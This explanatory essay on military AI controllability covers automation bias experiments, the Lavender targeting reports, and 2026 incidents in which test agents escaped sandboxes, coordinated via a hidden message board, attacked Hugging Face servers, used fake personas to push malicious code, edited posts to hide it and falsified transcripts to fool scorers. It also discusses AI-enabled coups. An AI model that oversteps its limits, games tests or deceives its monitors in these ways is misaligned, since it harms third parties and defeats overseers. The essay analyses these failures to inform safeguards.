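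There is no well-documented case of a foreign developer making its AI more controllable because another country's armed forces demanded it. Military contracts are often secret, so a Turkish or Estonian company may have added an abort link for an American buyer without telling anyone. American pressure did constrain the Israeli manufacturer of the Harpy, but over who received the weapon rather than how people controlled it. The Pentagon's wording has spread furthest, to NATO and then to nearly 60 governments, but it will affect developers in those countries only when their own governments test systems against it.

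## Does control that satisfies an army make advanced AI safe?

Even if the Pentagon's requirements reached every developer, they would help only to the extent that they covered the failures that matter. The optimists' fourth claim is that they do cover them. An army is broadly satisfied if a person approves the attacks it considers important, someone can stop the others, and the system obeys the chain of command. With advanced AI, the person approving attacks may accept whatever the system proposes, and an order to stop may come too late. Obedience is also dangerous if the wrong person gives the orders.

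### The person who agrees with the machine

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, weakens a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. An operator with this bias can still reject a target the system proposes, but rarely sees a reason to.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to AI in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. They randomly varied whether the adviser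 was an AI or a human analyst, whether its description mentioned extensive testing or testing still under way, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. So trust in AI advice seems to rise with a little familiarity and then fall as familiarity grows. People who had got every practice aircraft right followed AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

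These rates cover both good and bad advice, so they measure how often participants deferred to the advice rather than how often they were wrong. The advice was wrong about half the time, even when it was described as extensively tested. Calling it "bias" when participants trusted that description makes their mistake sound less reasonable than it was.

In a newer experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, civilians had an estimated 18 per cent chance of switching to its wrong answer, compared with 8 per cent for cadets. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it had not, while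 testing made little difference to the civilians.

This is encouraging for armies because it suggests that military education helps. But the cadets made only 20 such errors, so the estimate is rough. They also judged just ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and an officer under fire or in the tenth hour of a shift may well be less careful.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should be about 519 rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 516. Its count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Real crews sometimes reject good advice. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing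 all 290 people on board, after their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, and its supervisor has learned to trust it and catches only one error in ten. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors and the supervisor misses 45 of them.

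The pace of work adds to the problem. An American corps using the Maven Smart System, software that helps find and identify targets, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If both handled the same number of targets, each of the 20 had a hundred times as many to judge.

### Target review in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to armed groups. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. At that rate, some 3,700 people could have been on the list by mistake. The officers also said that early in the war, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man.

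The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that officers made decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They discuss this in one footnote, and outsiders can't determine how long officers spent on each name without the army's review records.

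Either account should worry anyone who relies on human approval. A reviewer with 20 seconds can check very little. But if commanders had accepted a high error rate, a careful reviewer with plenty of time could have followed the rules and still approved the wrong people. In that case the remedy is a stricter threshold, which only the commanders can set.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from users relying on it too much, rather than from the technology itself. That explanation fits Lavender and Patriot fairly well, but fits the AI agents of summer 2026 much less well because nobody had approved what they did.

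### The agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, and kept each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or contact one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did both through a shared service for installing software, where they left messages for one another. On 11 July they began running commands on servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

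OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, though a few left and described the hacking as unethical.

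METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact its own non-public information. The investigators also had to use unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The counts are therefore approximate, but an error of even a few hundred agents would not change the overall findings much.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code, the agent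 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Human approval worked here, probably because the maintainer had time to review the code and no reason to trust its author. An officer who receives a recommendation from the army's own software may have less time to check it and more reason to trust it.

Both sets of tests made bad behaviour more likely. AISI allowed internet access, switched off the usual safety filters, and in some runs worded the task so that agents wrongly concluded they could not solve it within its limits. OpenAI also left out safeguards, and later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. So these incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent will attack someone. However, The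 Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, so one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

### Stopping a weapon and correcting an agent

Armies base their idea of an override largely on weapons, and capable AI agents differ from weapons in ways that make an override less useful.

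| | Attack drone | Capable software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What people must monitor | Its position, its target and the time it has left | Its reasoning, messages and accounts, and whatever it leaves on other computers |
| How fast harm spreads | One strike at a time, within the drone's range | To several organisations within hours or days |
| Whether it can avoid correction | Not deliberately, though jamming may block an abort | It may alter records or find a new route after a repair |
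| Whether one order stops every copy | Headquarters can ground the fleet but may not reach drones in flight | Yes on the developer's own machines, but not for copies or programs elsewhere |

A better stop button would have made little difference to AISI or OpenAI, because people could stop the agents in these incidents fairly quickly once they noticed them. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then many of the attacking agents had already finished, because a large number of runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish.

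OpenAI could have noticed much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and accessing the internet, which was forbidden, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp the significance of these findings. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made another.

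OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents in about five days, an average of nearly 300 every half hour. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically. If that works, the best override for an agent may be one that no person has to operate, which is awkward for armies whose rules focus on human judgment. The American definition of controllability doesn't mention people, so it leaves room for such an override.

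Monitoring also becomes less reliable when the agent can change what its supervisors see. A drone's camera may send back a misleading picture, but the drone does not choose the picture to mislead its operator. METR found that AI agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, for instance by making the record show one command while the computer ran another. The trials were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, but a supervisor who relied on the same record would also be misled. Researchers have also found that some models resist shutdown in some tests.

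The programs and accounts an agent sets up can remain after it is stopped. Some of OpenAI's agents set up small programs that would send information to the others after their own runs had ended. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had created. Whoever stops such an agent must also close its accounts, cancel the passwords it has collected and remove its code, possibly from computers that belong to someone else. If a model copied itself to outside computers, its developer's order to stop would not reach the copy.

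### What the American definitions would catch

OpenAI's agents arguably met NSPM-11's definition of controllable in early July, since the company owned suitable monitors and could end any run. But it did not use the monitors where it needed them. A test would catch this failure only if it measured how long the user takes to notice a violation that testers have planted. To catch falsified records, testers would also have to give the system a chance to mislead them.

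Steerability, which concerns a system's objectives, might catch more, depending on how an agency applies it. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which was close to the objective OpenAI had given them. On a narrow reading they were steerable, because the problem was the methods they used. If the objectives include limits, such as leaving other companies' computers alone, the agents clearly failed. An agency that wants this protection therefore has to write those limits into its tests.

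Neither definition covers a supervisor who approves everything, because both describe the AI system, whereas automation bias depends on the user's training, workload and orders.

### The danger of perfect obedience

Suppose an army solved all these problems and had AI that did exactly what its commanders ordered. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that such AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. They note that even dictators today depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet government planned an assault on the Russian parliament, but elite troops did not carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

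This dependence can protect against a plot even when each commander would probably join it. If a plotter needs ten unit commanders, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of going along, the chance that all ten will is about 3 per cent. If the plotter can replace those units with obedient machines, the commanders' cooperation is no longer needed.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers:

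- leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone
- AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect
- a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons

*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its own report, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to plot a coup, even in established democracies.

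The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts. Current drones don't pose the full danger, because people still have to arm, repair and launch them. But a ruler could reduce the number of people who might refuse orders long before AI replaces them all. The PLA's request for a system to control dozens of aircraft from a distance is a small step in that direction, whatever its purpose.

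Using AI to seize power would also be risky for the plotter. A reader's comment under *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily have people check it. It might then be very easy for a misaligned AI to take power instead.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to frontier AI among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon already does this to some extent. Using several suppliers protects it against a secret loyalty in one supplier's systems, but not against a commander whom all the systems obey.

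### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes a partial substitute for soldiers who might refuse unlawful orders. It argues that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, and therefore to refuse orders to break them, unlike "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever they served. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, so the proposal extends an existing military principle. On paper, it is also compatible with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, since the agent would refuse only what the law forbids.

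Commanders can reasonably reply that refusal weakens command and that the AI will sometimes refuse by mistake. Suppose one order in 100,000 is unlawful, and an AI refuses all of these but also refuses one lawful order in 1,000. In a million orders, it would block 10 unlawful orders and about 1,000 lawful ones. Some of the blocked lawful orders might be to intercept missiles, which is close to what worried the D.C. Circuit judges about Claude. An enemy could also try to trigger refusals, for instance by painting red crosses on its ammunition trucks.

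The AI also depends on its users for the facts. A president who wanted to arrest the legislature could tell it that terrorists had seized the building and give it a legal opinion that the operation was lawful. Soldiers can check such a claim by looking out of the window or phoning their families, but software at a headquarters may have only the information that staff there have entered.

These objections are much weaker against a narrower rule, such as one requiring an AI to refuse to take part in using force against its own country's legislature, courts or civilians until several independent officials have confirmed the order. That rule would never apply to missile crews, and a few hours' delay usually does little harm to a lawful domestic operation. The AI should do no more than decline and report the order, and should still let authorised people shut it down, so that refusal doesn't turn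 into resistance to correction.

Even a narrow rule could fail if the plotter controlled the model. A government that runs its own copy could train the refusals out, as researchers largely did with Llama 2. The rule would therefore need protection outside the model, such as requiring two separate institutions to approve any change to it.

### What an army would pay for

Armies have good reasons to pay for some of the missing protections. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" on the board. An enemy who reached a military agent could send it the same message. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and an army should want that at least as much as any business does. It should also want monitoring that catches misbehaviour quickly, and agents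 that stay within their assigned limits when they discover new tools or passwords.

Military demand may favour persistence in cases where it would be safer for an agent to stop. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI wants agents to ask for help or stop safely when a task is impossible. A general may prefer an agent that keeps trying, because one that gives up whenever the enemy makes its task harder is little use in war. Buyers could ask for both persistence and safe stopping, but they would have to test for safe stopping separately.

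An army's contracts also cover little of what happens before delivery. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, when no military operator was there to stop them. An army could refuse to buy from a developer with poor internal controls, but it would have to inspect the developer's laboratories to know, and a general who urgently wanted the newest model might not insist on an inspection.

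Commanders have the least reason to pay for protection against themselves. They would gladly fund a search for AI that is secretly loyal to a supplier or a foreign state. They are much less likely to fund AI that can refuse their orders, or to keep extra soldiers because some might disobey a coup plotter. In a democracy, the legislature could demand both, but it would have to act while the armed forces still needed enough people for their refusal to matter.
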